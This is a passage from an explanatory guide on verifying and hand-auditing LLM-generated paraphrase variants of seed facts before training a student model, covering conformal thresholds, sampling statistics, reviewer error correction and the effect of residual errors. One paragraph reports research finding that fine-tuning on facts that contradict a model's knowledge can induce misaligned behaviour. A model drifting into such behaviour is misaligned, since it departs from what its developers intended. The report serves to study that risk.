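Using a different model as verifier is therefore a sensible default. It doesn't guarantee independence, since models are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the generator and both judges came from OpenAI, and only the NLI model came from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues used different models to write and to check, but Qwen3-8B did both of the checks. Combining filters that work in different ways is safer. A text search for "3 March 2026" will catch a wrong month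 even if a language model would accept it, and a language model can catch a missing "not" that the search can't detect.

Over several rounds of generation, a verifier's bias can also build up ("Using the trained model to generate the next round").

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

The thresholds so far (0.75, 0.80, 0.95) are mostly conventions. Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering with Confidence*, choose theirs by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from checked examples and limits how often it will fail. In its basic form, the method would work like this for Marlow, with a permitted failure rate α of 10%:

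1. Pick 50 of the 200 seeds at random and have a trusted checker label all 1,000 of their variants as sound or faulty. This is the *calibration set*.
2. Have a cheap verifier give every variant in the batch a score from 0 to 1 for faithfulness.
3. For each of the 50 seeds, note the highest score that any faulty variant received, or 0 if it has no faulty variants. Accepting only scores above this number would have kept out all of that seed's errors.
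4. Sort the 50 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 46th as the threshold. The position is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, where n is the number of calibration seeds.
5. Accept the variants of the other 150 seeds that score above the threshold.

For any one of those 150 seeds, the chance that no faulty variant gets through is at least 90%. Adding the highest score among the new seed's faulty variants to the list makes 51 scores. If the new seed is no different in kind from the other 50, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 51 positions, so the probability that it falls at or below the 46th is at least 46/51, or 90.2%.

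The guarantee limits the average number of seeds that let through an error, here to at most 15 of the 150. Each of those seeds could let through several faulty variants, so the guarantee does not determine the residual error rate. It also depends on the calibration seeds being *exchangeable* with the rest, which means that any ordering of all the seeds was equally likely. This fails if the developer calibrates on the first 50 seeds in the file and those are all release dates, or changes the generator's prompt after calibration. A stricter guarantee also needs more labels. With α at 1%, fewer than 99 calibration seeds give no usable threshold, so the method has to reject every variant.

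Wu and colleagues extend this to allow a set number of bad texts per source instead of none, and they adjust the threshold for each source according to the calibration examples it most resembles. The adjustment makes the guarantee approximate. In their text experiments, the trusted checker was itself a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the cheap verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The guarantee therefore covered agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro, including any mistakes that model made.

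The method doesn't guarantee that any sound variants will be kept, either. Sinha also set thresholds by conformal prediction, which guarantees a catch rate, and the embedding filter that rejected every faithful answer came close to its target of 95%. No threshold works well if the score doesn't separate sound variants from faulty ones.

### Whether filtering improves the student

There is modest evidence that filters produce better students, but little of it comes from restating facts. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano extend medical symptom descriptions, statistics abstracts and Twitter messages with new sentences, then trained a small student model to classify them by diagnosis, topic or emotion. With their filter, the student did up to 3 percentage points better than with no generated text. Unfiltered text helped with diagnoses but not with the other two tasks. The filter made little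 difference when they generated the text at a low temperature, because the outputs were so similar.

The results were less orderly in an image experiment where half of the added pictures were deliberately made bad. Accuracy was 78.6% with no added pictures, 80.2% with all of them, 82.3% with the adjusted conformal filter, and 76.3% with the basic conformal filter, which was worse than adding nothing. The averages cover only five runs and some varied by several points, but a filter that guarantees a limit on errors evidently doesn't always make the student model more accurate.

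In January 2026, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes only the obvious errors (*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*). They had models edit texts in six languages just enough to change a classifier's prediction, then added the edited texts to a student model's training data, each labeled by the model that had edited it. A program could find edits that left the text unchanged or were in the wrong language, but not botched negations or texts that contradicted themselves. The table gives the student's accuracy on an entailment test.

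| Language | No generated text | All generated text | Obvious errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.22% | 73.45% | 73.62% |
| Arabic | 63.21% | 64.89% | 65.26% |
| German | 67.60% | 68.42% | 69.07% |
| Spanish | 68.72% | 69.94% | 71.12% |

The filter added between 0.17 and 1.18 points. The researchers report larger gains for Hindi (2.34) and Swahili (2.15), but the unfiltered scores they give for those languages match their results on a different test, topic classification. If the figures belong to that test, the student still scored lower with the filtered Hindi data (78.10%) than with no generated data (80.81%). They report only one random seed, so the smaller gains could be partly chance. An unchanged text could also be a worse fault in their experiments than for Marlow, because a text that kept its wording but got a new label was a wrong example, whereas a copied Marlow seed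 is only redundant.

Two other results are less encouraging. As the previous section described, removing the fact check from AFCS hardly changed the student's scores. When Dal Bianco and colleagues trained on their filtered paraphrases, translation scores rose from 9.56 to 10.33 on a German data set, fell from 94.38 to 92.22 on a Greek one, and stayed near 1.2 on an Argentinian one. They did not train on unfiltered paraphrases, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

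### What strict filters throw away

Filters also remove variety, which was the reason for making variants. Wu and colleagues measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is higher when a collection of text is less predictable.

| Data | No generated text | Unfiltered | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom descriptions | 6.92 | 8.52 | 8.02 |
| Statistics abstracts | 9.64 | 9.83 | 9.76 |
| Twitter messages | 8.69 | 9.34 | 8.96 |

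They call the loss relatively small, but the filter removed about 31% of the variety that generation had added for the symptoms, 37% for the abstracts and 58% for the Twitter messages.

Allowing one bad text per source produced a better student than allowing none or two. Allowing none left too little new material. This result may not carry over to Marlow, where a bad variant can contain a false date rather than a slightly implausible symptom.

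False rejections are also unlikely to be spread evenly across the different kinds of variant. Similarity thresholds favour near copies, and Liu and colleagues reinforced this by keeping only the 20 synonym versions most similar to the original. For Marlow, a filter that rejects 180 sound variants loses only 5% of them. But if half of the sound variants were questions and all 180 rejections were questions, it would lose 10% of the questions, the form that gives the student practice at answering requests.

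The developer can find such a pattern by counting acceptances separately for each style of variant and for each seed. If the filter rejects one style far more often than the others, someone should read a few of the rejects before deciding whether the generator or the filter caused the failures. A seed with only three or four surviving variants needs more of them, or the student will be trained on that fact less than on the others. For four questions, fewer than five rewordings passed the checks, so Liu and colleagues wrote the missing ones by hand.

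## Checking a sample by hand

The Marlow filter's catch rate of 90% and false rejection rate of 5% are invented. A developer with a real filter has to measure these rates by having people compare some variants with their seeds. The same audit gives an estimate of how many faulty variants will reach the student, and examples of their errors.

An audit can't show whether the seeds are true, and it misses anything absent from the set it samples. *RSI-Prime* (2026), which describes training AI agents to train other models, audits 400 labeled records of the agents' decisions and notes that such a sample can't reveal how many decisions the labeling missed. For Marlow, if the filter rejected all 20 variants of a seed, no sample of the accepted variants would reveal that they were missing.

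### Preparing the reviewers

The developer should write down what counts as a fault before anyone starts reading. Two careful people could disagree about a variant that dates Marlow's release to "early March 2026" or calls the support desk "customer service". Such choices affect the results. An AI system audited the fact checker that Wang and colleagues built for their study of "humanizers", and the checker's precision ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 and its recall from 0.93 to 1.00, depending on the interpretation of four ambiguous rules.

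A short trial will expose most of the gaps in the written rule. In *QUEST* (2026), which describes training data for AI research agents, all the annotators judged the same small set of examples to align their criteria before they audited a random sample of the final data. For Marlow, 20 variants would probably be enough for a trial, and they shouldn't count towards the result.

The reviewer needs to see each variant beside its seed, along with the instruction the generator received, because the instruction determines whether an omission is a fault. The filter's result should stay hidden, since people may read less carefully if they know a variant has already passed.

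*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes an audit with these precautions. The researchers had edited the evidence in contracts and other rule-based cases and labeled what each edited text supported. Three reviewers independently read a random 400 of the 6,913 edited pairs. They could see the original case and its labels, but not the labels for the edited version, the models' judgments or one another's answers. After settling their differences, they disagreed with the existing label for the edited evidence in 37 of the 400 pairs. The reviewers in *RSI-Prime* saw each label together with the reasons for it, and accepted at least 97.5% on every criterion. It is easier to approve a justified answer than to produce one, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to hiding the labels.

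Reviewers can also answer each question themselves before seeing the generated answer. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three annotators labeled 300 generated reviews without seeing the intended labels. A Marlow reviewer could answer each question in the same way, using only the seed.

One person can read the whole Marlow sample while another independently reads a third of it, with a third person settling disagreements by the written rule. Simple agreement between reviewers is a poor measure of their care, because two people who approve everything agree every time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

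$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer had rejected the same number of examples as they actually did, but picked them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Kappa is unstable when faults are rare. On one criterion in *RSI-Prime*, the reviewers agreed on 399 of 400 records, but kappa was only 0.799. These figures imply that both reviewers rejected the same two records and one reviewer also rejected a third. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.66, so the developer should report the counts as well.

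### What 300 variants can show

Suppose the reviewers read a random 300 of the 3,460 variants that passed the filter and find no faults. The true fault rate could still be above zero. If a share p of the variants is faulty, the chance that 300 independent draws miss every fault is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20, so about 1% is the 95% upper confidence limit.

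For a clean sample of n variants, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, gives the rule for samples of more than 30. The guide also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms, since a careless search can miss them. The Marlow developer would need 600 clean variants to lower the limit to 0.5%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Checking 3,000 is close enough to checking all 3,460 that the developer might as well read the full set.

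In the invented example, 1.16% of the accepted variants are faulty, so a sample of 300 would contain three or four faults on average. When a sample does contain faults, the *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval never goes below zero, unlike the one from the simpler "plus or minus" formula. For *Self-Instruct*, where a researcher judged 54% of 200 items valid in every part, the interval is about 47% to 61%. Three faults in 300 Marlow variants would give 0.3% to 2.9%. An audit of this size can distinguish a fault rate of 1% from 10%, but not from 2%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many variants.

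### When variants share a seed

These formulas assume that draws are independent, but variants of the same seed often share a fault. Suppose the generator misread two Marlow seeds, and the filter accepted all 20 variants of each. All 40 faulty variants left in the data then come from those two seeds, and the chance of finding them depends on how the sample is drawn.

| What the reviewers read | Number of variants | Chance of missing both bad seeds |
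|---|---|---|
| Every accepted variant of 15 random seeds | About 260 | 85.5% |
| Variants chosen at random from the whole pile | 300 | 2.6% |
| One accepted variant of each of the 200 seeds | 200 | 0% |

Checking one variant from each of the 200 seeds is certain to find both bad seeds, since all their variants are faulty. Reading the variants seed by seed means the reviewer only has to learn each seed once, but 15 random seeds have an 85.5% chance (185/200 × 184/199) of including neither bad one.

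This plan has no such guarantee for scattered errors. If the 40 faults belonged to 40 different seeds, a sample of 200 variants would miss them all about 9% of the time, whether the developer took one per seed or drew them at random. Taking one per seed is therefore the better way to choose 200 variants to read. A developer with time to read 300 could add a second variant from 100 randomly chosen seeds.

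Taking one variant per seed slightly distorts the estimated fault rate if the filter left some seeds with fewer variants than others. To correct this, the developer weights each reading by the number of accepted variants its seed has. In the example, the two faults in 200 readings represent 40 variants out of 3,460, so the estimated fault rate is 1.16% instead of 1%.

Statisticians describe the cost of reading several variants per seed with the *design effect*:

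$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of variants read per seed, and ρ measures how strongly faults are correlated among variants of the same seed. It is 0 if a fault in one variant makes faults in the others no more or less likely, and 1 if a seed's variants are always all sound or all faulty. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent variants that would be equally informative. The table shows this number for three ways of reading 300 variants.

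| Sample | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variants from each of 150 seeds | 300 | 273 | 200 | 150 |
| 5 variants from each of 60 seeds | 300 | 214 | 100 | 60 |
| 20 variants from each of 15 seeds | 300 | 103 | 29 | 15 |

In the worst case, 300 readings give only as much information as 15 independent ones. If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would then be 18% instead of 1%.

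The developer usually doesn't know ρ in advance, but can calculate an interval for the fault rate without it by resampling whole seeds. A program draws 200 seeds at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and takes each one with all of its audited variants. It calculates the fault rate for that draw and repeats the process thousands of times. The range left after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5% of the rates is the 95% interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples 82 scientific papers in the same way.

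A review of their "humanizer" study led Wang and colleagues to make a similar change, resampling whole articles instead of passages. No interval endpoint moved by more than 0.012, but their 92 passages came from 68 articles, so few of them shared a source. Resampling doesn't help when an audit finds no errors, because every resample will also contain none.

### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

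Reviewers also miss faults and flag sound variants. A reviewer's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty variants they flag, and their *specificity* is the share of sound variants they approve. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses both to estimate the true fault rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 4% of the Marlow variants. The estimated share of faulty variants is then 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 variants, about 26 would be faulty, and the reviewer would flag about 20 of those along with about 20 sound ones.

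The developer can measure sensitivity, the share of faulty variants the reviewer catches, by adding variants with known faults to the reviewer's list. The faults should be subtle, such as a missing "usually", because a sentence about the wrong product is easy to notice. To measure specificity, the share of sound variants the reviewer accepts, the developer needs variants that several people have already confirmed as sound.

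Measuring the reviewer's error rates on planted faults and sound variants adds uncertainty, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes in its interval for the corrected rate. Suppose the reviewer flagged 12 of 300 Marlow variants, caught 40 of 50 planted faults, and approved 98 of 100 sound variants. By the paper's method, the true fault rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 7%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two experimental conditions could also have been zero, so the researchers did not treat it as a headline result.

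Most of the uncertainty in the Marlow example comes from specificity. Nearly all the variants are sound, so a small error in specificity greatly changes the expected number of false alarms. The simplest remedy is to have another person check all 12 flags. If six are real faults, the confirmed rate is 2%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives 2.5%. If the original reviewer had found nothing in 300 variants, the same division would raise the upper limit from 1% to 1.25%.

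The formula gives a negative error rate if the reviewer flags fewer variants than their false alarms alone should produce, for example if specificity is 98% but only 1% of variants are flagged. Researchers usually replace the negative rate with zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result is unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

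### Why the rejected variants need an audit too

If the developer audits only the accepted variants, they learn how many are faulty but not how well the filter works. A 1% fault rate could come from a good filter or from a generator that made few mistakes to begin with. The filter could also be discarding thousands of sound variants.

*VisionFoundry* (2026) describes a system that generates pictures to match statements and uses a model as verifier. To measure how well the verifier filters, the researchers checked all 140 pictures from one run, including the 40 that it had rejected. The verifier caught 30 of the 31 wrong pictures (97%) and rejected 10 of the 109 correct ones (9%). With only 31 wrong pictures, the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 84% to 99%.

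In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) checked both the paraphrases their filter accepted and those it rejected. They had two models reword sentences that express stereotypes, in four languages, for tests of bias in language models. The filter accepted a paraphrase if its embedding similarity to the original was at least 0.7 and an NLI model gave a probability of at most 0.8 that the two sentences contradicted each other. Native speakers then judged 100 pairs in each language: 80 that had passed the filter, 10 that had failed it, and 10 attention checks that paired a sentence with a paraphrase of a different one. The researchers shuffled the pairs so that their order did not reveal which had passed.

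| Language | Accepted by the filter: people also accepted | Rejected by the filter: people also rejected |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.5% of 80 | 3 of 10 |
| Spanish | 96.2% of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Russian | 91.2% of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Chinese | 96.2% of 80 | 0 of 10 |

People approved 33 of the 40 paraphrases that the filter had rejected. Stepanova and colleagues conclude that their thresholds may be conservative, which suited them because they cared more about clean data than about keeping every good paraphrase. Checking only the accepted paraphrases would not have revealed this. Ten rejects per language is a very small sample, though, and even the Chinese result is compatible with up to a quarter of the rejects being faulty.

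They also shuffled the order of the two sentences in each pair. That is fine for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but a Marlow reviewer has to know which sentence is the seed to tell an added claim from a dropped one.

To calculate a catch rate, the developer has to scale each sample up to the size of its pile. Suppose the Marlow reviewers read 300 accepted variants and 100 rejected ones, with these results:

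| Pile | Size | Sample | Faulty in sample | Estimated faulty in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,460 | 300 | 3 | 35 |
| Rejected | 540 | 100 | 67 | 362 |

The filter caught about 362 of 397 faulty variants (91%) and rejected about 178 of 3,603 sound ones (5%). The catch rate is uncertain because it depends on just three faults found in the sample of accepted variants. By the Wilson interval, the full set of accepted variants could contain from 12 to 100 faulty ones, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%, even if the estimate for the rejected variants is exactly right.

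### After a failed audit

The developer should decide what fault rate is acceptable before seeing the audit results. If the audit finds a higher rate, deleting the faulty variants in the sample does little good, because the reviewers have read only 9% of the accepted variants. The right repair depends on how the faults are distributed.

If the errors cluster in one style, the developer should rewrite the instruction for that style and generate those variants again. If several variants of one seed share a fault, the seed itself may be ambiguous, and the safest course is to remove all its variants, fix the seed's wording and generate them again. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* describes a similar step in a separate, model-assisted review, which removed every edit of a piece of evidence if that evidence didn't belong to the condition it was supposed to support. The review sample included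 one pair from each group of related cases, plus extra pairs from types of edit that often went wrong. The paper notes that such a sample is good for finding errors but gives a biased estimate of their frequency.

Some faults follow a pattern that a program can detect. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a training set of generated programming problems, each with a solution and tests. The researchers checked 150 problems by hand and found that 12.7% had a wrong solution and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs in the tests. Of the wrong outputs, 94% were blank answers that arose because the problem didn't specify a standard input and output format. The researchers added a rule that rejects these problems before building the final training set.

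Scattered faults with no common cause are harder to fix. The developer can raise the filter's threshold or add another verifier, but either change will also remove more good variants. If an error would have serious consequences, people should read every variant that could contain it. At one minute per variant, another invented figure, reading all 3,460 would take about 58 hours. But if only ten of the seeds concern safety, reading their variants would take about three hours.

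After any repair, the developer needs a fresh random sample, because rechecking the old one would confirm only that the known faults are gone. A developer who kept redrawing without repairing anything would eventually pass by luck, since even with 40 faults in the pile, about one in 38 samples of 300 would be clean.

### Letting a model do the reading

A model could read all 3,460 variants for a few dollars, but its overall agreement with the reviewers is a poor test of whether it can replace them. If 1.16% of the variants are faulty, a model that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98.8% of the time.

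The test should measure the model's sensitivity and specificity separately, on variants that people have labeled without seeing its answers. The labeled set can contain a much higher share of faulty variants than the real pile, since the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for the difference. But the faults have to resemble the ones that survive the filter. Faults in the rejected variants are probably easier to spot, because one verifier has already caught them.

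Models can check answers well when the comparison is simple. Wang and colleagues used a model to mark the answers of student models they had trained on AFCS data against an answer key. They reviewed 500 of its decisions, sampled across student sizes, training methods and verdicts, and agreed with 493.

The results in *MeditronFO* (2026) are much worse. A clinician read 60 items of generated medical training data and found factual errors in six. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each caught three of the six. Their kappas of 0.23 and 0.29 imply that they also flagged about nine and seven items, respectively, in which the clinician found no factual error. Six errors are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but a reviewer that misses half of them can't certify a batch as free of errors. Marlow's variants should be easier to judge than medical advice because the seed contains everything the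 reviewer needs.

A statistical correction can't make up for a model judge that misses a kind of fault completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which a model judge flagged nothing, but people confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's specificity.

The reviewing model should differ from the filter, for the same reason that the filter should differ from the generator. *X-Coder* reports a related benefit of mixing models when several AI-written solutions vote on the correct output of a test. Four solutions from one model picked the right output 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for two solutions from each of two models.

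Even a suitable model has to be checked against human labels. In one example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, where the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points took about 200 human-labeled examples, however many items the model judged. For a pile as small as Marlow's, people could spend that labeling time on the audit itself. The model can still help by reading every variant and flagging suspicious ones for the reviewers, who should also read a random sample of the ones it approves.

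## How surviving errors affect the trained model

Of the 3,460 variants that passed the Marlow filter, 40 were faulty, a residual error rate of 1.16%. The student might learn nothing false if these errors are spread across many facts, but if they are concentrated on two, it might learn the false versions so well that it never gives the right answer for either.

If the 40 faulty variants come from 40 different seeds, each of those seeds has about 17 accepted variants, one faulty and about 16 correct. If the generator instead got two seeds wrong in all 20 variants of each, and the filter accepted them all, the student model is trained on each wrong fact 20 times and never on the correct version.

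### Why one error rate can do different damage

Suppose the student meets the correct month *a* times and a wrong month *b* times after the same words. If *p* is the probability it gives the correct month, and the wrong month gets the rest, these tokens contribute

$$\text{loss} = -a\ln p - b\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p = a/(a + b). Training therefore pushes the student towards the frequencies in its data. With 16 correct dates and one wrong one, p is 0.94. With no correct dates and 20 wrong ones, it is 0.

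An average score can hide this difference. If the developer asks one question about each of the 200 seeds at a temperature of 1, the scattered errors produce about 1.2% wrong answers (40 seeds, each answered wrongly one time in 17) and the concentrated errors produce 1% (two seeds, always answered wrongly). At a temperature of 0, the student always picks the more likely month, so the scattered errors disappear and the concentrated ones remain.

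Sound variants can only outvote an error that they contradict. The table extends the reasoning to other kinds of error.

| Error | In one variant of a seed | In every variant of a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed date | About 16 correct dates outweigh it | The student learns the wrong date |
| Dropped date | The other variants supply the date | The student never learns the date |
| Lost "usually" | The other variants keep the qualifier | The student overstates the claim |
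| Invented reply time | Nothing contradicts it, but the student meets it only once | The student learns it like any other fact |

The calculation also assumes that the same words come before the month each time, but the wording of real variants differs. If the only one of the 17 variants phrased as a question has the wrong date, a user's question may be closer to that variant than to the 16 correct statements.

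### Experiments with planted errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) is the most direct test of scattered and systematic errors. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

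Krestnikov then divided the probability the model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The second figure rose to 49.3% when only solutions of equal length were compared, so the model had essentially no preference between correct solutions and ones that consistently followed the false rule.

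The gap was wider when the models had to write out solutions themselves. The 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. Part of this gap arises because random errors spread probability across many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one even with less than half of the total. With nine correct variants about Marlow, the right date would be the most likely answer if eleven others each gave a different wrong date, but not if all eleven gave 3 May.

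Krestnikov also added more random errors per problem, using a slightly wider set of problems.

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share expected from copying frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct solution kept more than its expected share throughout. With the false rule, the model preferred whichever solution was in the majority. When 60% of the data followed the rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

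The contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, but the advantage over random errors was only 4 to 7 points. It was absent in the main experiment below 86 million parameters, where the measure is less reliable. One exception was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. The correct solution still got 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, and withdrew an earlier claim that models prefer whichever set of answers is simpler to describe.

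In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to the two bad Marlow seeds. They taught a pretrained model one of two conflicting versions of facts about invented people, such as whether a woman called Mira Telka was an astrophysicist or an architect. Its answers matched the version it had learned 94.8% of the time for the first version and 95.4% for the second. The model learned either version about equally well, with no competing version in the data and no earlier knowledge of these people.

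None of this measures Marlow's situation directly. In Krestnikov's experiments, at least half of the data was wrong and the models had no pretraining, whereas Marlow's student would be a pretrained model with about 1% faulty data. It is reasonable to predict that 16 sound variants will outweigh one faulty one, but the evidence is thin. It is much safer to predict that a student will learn an error repeated in all 20 variants.

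### Errors about things the student already knows

A student model that already has some knowledge of a subject may be less likely to learn a false statement about it. *Rote Learning Considered Useful (2025)* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered versions of facts. Before this training, the model could correctly answer questions about 30% of the original facts.

| Answers after training on the altered facts | Facts it could answer before | Facts it could not |
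|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, without the altered one | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Both the correct and the altered answer | 37.2% | Not reported |
| Altered answer | 29.1% (without the correct one) | 55.6% |
| Neither | 21.4% | 37.2% |

Already knowing a fact protected the model somewhat, but it still gave the altered answer, alone or alongside the correct one, for two-thirds of the facts it had known. Marlow's release date is a fact the student doesn't already know, so if all the variants are wrong, it has no earlier knowledge to counter the error.

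Earlier knowledge can also be wrong. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often fails to correct a base model's wrong answer when the model is confident in it. A student built on another company's chatbot may have a firm answer about who made it, and 16 correct variants might not be enough to change that. The developer can look for such cases by asking the model about each seed before fine-tuning and noting any wrong answer to which it gives a high probability. The paper's remedy is continued pretraining on verified documents about those facts before fine-tuning.

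A variant's style may also affect what the model learns. *Formality is Favored* (2024) describes experiments in which models learned from conflicting biographies. According to Krestnikov's summary, the models favoured formality and surface quality when sources disagreed. An incorrect variant written like a press release could therefore influence the model more than a correct one written like a casual chat.

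Training on false facts may even affect unrelated behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts that contradict its knowledge can induce misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. Besides using deliberately false data, the researchers took 12 recent events for which the base model strongly preferred the true outcome, and trained it on a false one. They point out that a model can't distinguish a true update from a false fact if the update contradicts what it learned earlier. This is unlikely to matter for a new product's release date, but could matter if a developer uses variants to overwrite well-known facts.

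### Learning a format from faulty examples

The best-known evidence that models can learn despite errors in their training data comes from *Self-Instruct*, where an expert found some fault in 46% of a sample of the data. After GPT-3 was trained on this data, its average ROUGE-L score against reference answers still rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 language tasks it had not trained on. An OpenAI model trained on private user data and human annotations scored only slightly higher, at 40.8.

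Most of that gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like. Before training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. An example with a wrong answer can still teach a model to respond to the instruction, use the right format and then stop. The gain on the 119 tasks levelled off after a few hundred of the more than 52,000 instructions, which fits this explanation. Jang and colleagues similarly found that practice with wrong capitals still taught a model to answer requests in a new form, though correct capitals worked much better.

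Errors still made the trained model worse. *Self-Instruct* used a stronger OpenAI model to rewrite every output in the data, then trained GPT-3 again. People rated the answers to 252 new instructions based on practical uses, and the new model did 10% better than the one trained on the original outputs. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from removing errors, because the stronger model may also have written clearer and more complete answers.

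These results are somewhat reassuring if the Marlow developer wants to teach the student to answer politely in two sentences, but they offer little reassurance about the release date. A wrong answer to one instruction can still teach the format that all the others share. Only a handful of variants include the release date, and one that gets it wrong doesn't help the student learn it.

### Grounded data and the student's accuracy

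The student should state fewer falsehoods if the generator is given the source passage and sticks to it. *It's All Training* tested this with models trained only on SYNTH, its Wikipedia-based collection. Each model was asked "What do you know about" each of 500 subjects chosen from the seed articles. Another model split each reply into claims and labeled each claim as supported by the Wikipedia article, contradicted by it, or inconclusive.

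In the table, precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and contradicted claims. The last column also counts inconclusive claims, and shows what share of a typical reply the article supported.

| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Supported share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-600M (SYNTH) | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | About 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
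| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | About 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| Baguettotron-MoE (SYNTH) | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | About 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | About 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |

The SYNTH models did well for the amount of text they were trained on. However, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE had slightly higher precision than Baguettotron-MoE, though within the margin of error, so the paper's claim that the SYNTH models had the highest precision in every size group is too strong. About one in five of the SYNTH models' checkable claims was false, even though the models were trained on grounded text and the subjects came from their own seeds.

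The researchers then asked both models about 600 subjects that were not in the seed collection. Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% for the seed subjects. OLMoE declined for 7%. When Baguettotron-MoE answered, its precision fell to 62%, while OLMoE's stayed at 81%. OLMoE had trained on trillions of tokens from the web, which probably covered many of the 600 subjects, so it had less need to decline.

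The test can't show how much of this came from grounding, because every other model in the table differs from the SYNTH models in its training data and in much else. SYNTH's roughly 100 questions per seed passage also trained its students intensively on the subjects in the main test, and its many questions that call for a refusal, correction or hedge could explain much of their tendency to decline. Isolating the effect of grounding would require training two students with the same seeds, the same questions and the same share of refusals, but giving the generator the source passage for only one of them.

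*It's All Training* also states that in methods without such grounding, the student model learns what the generator made up. It cites two papers for this claim, but neither measures the effect.

In the work by Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, the harmful training data consisted of biographies of people GPT-4 had invented on purpose, so it tested the effect of unfamiliar facts rather than mistakes in restating familiar ones. The paper's one relevant comparison is between fine-tuning a model on real Wikipedia texts and fine-tuning it on GPT-4's paraphrases of them. With the paraphrases, 34.8% of the model's claims about other people were correct, compared with 32.7% with the originals. On medical subjects, the paraphrases did slightly worse, at 68.0% against 69.9%. Any errors in the paraphrases evidently did not do much general harm, but the test did not measure whether the model learned those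 particular errors.

The other is Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*. They warn that a language model may change facts when it paraphrases, but they cite a survey for this and do not test it. In their closest experiment, a program randomly inserted, deleted and swapped words in invented biographies. A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered none of the questions exactly right after training on the damaged text, and 7.1% after training on the clean text. Random edits damage grammar as well as facts, so this result is a poor guide to the effect of training on fluent paraphrases that contain a single error, such as a wrong month.

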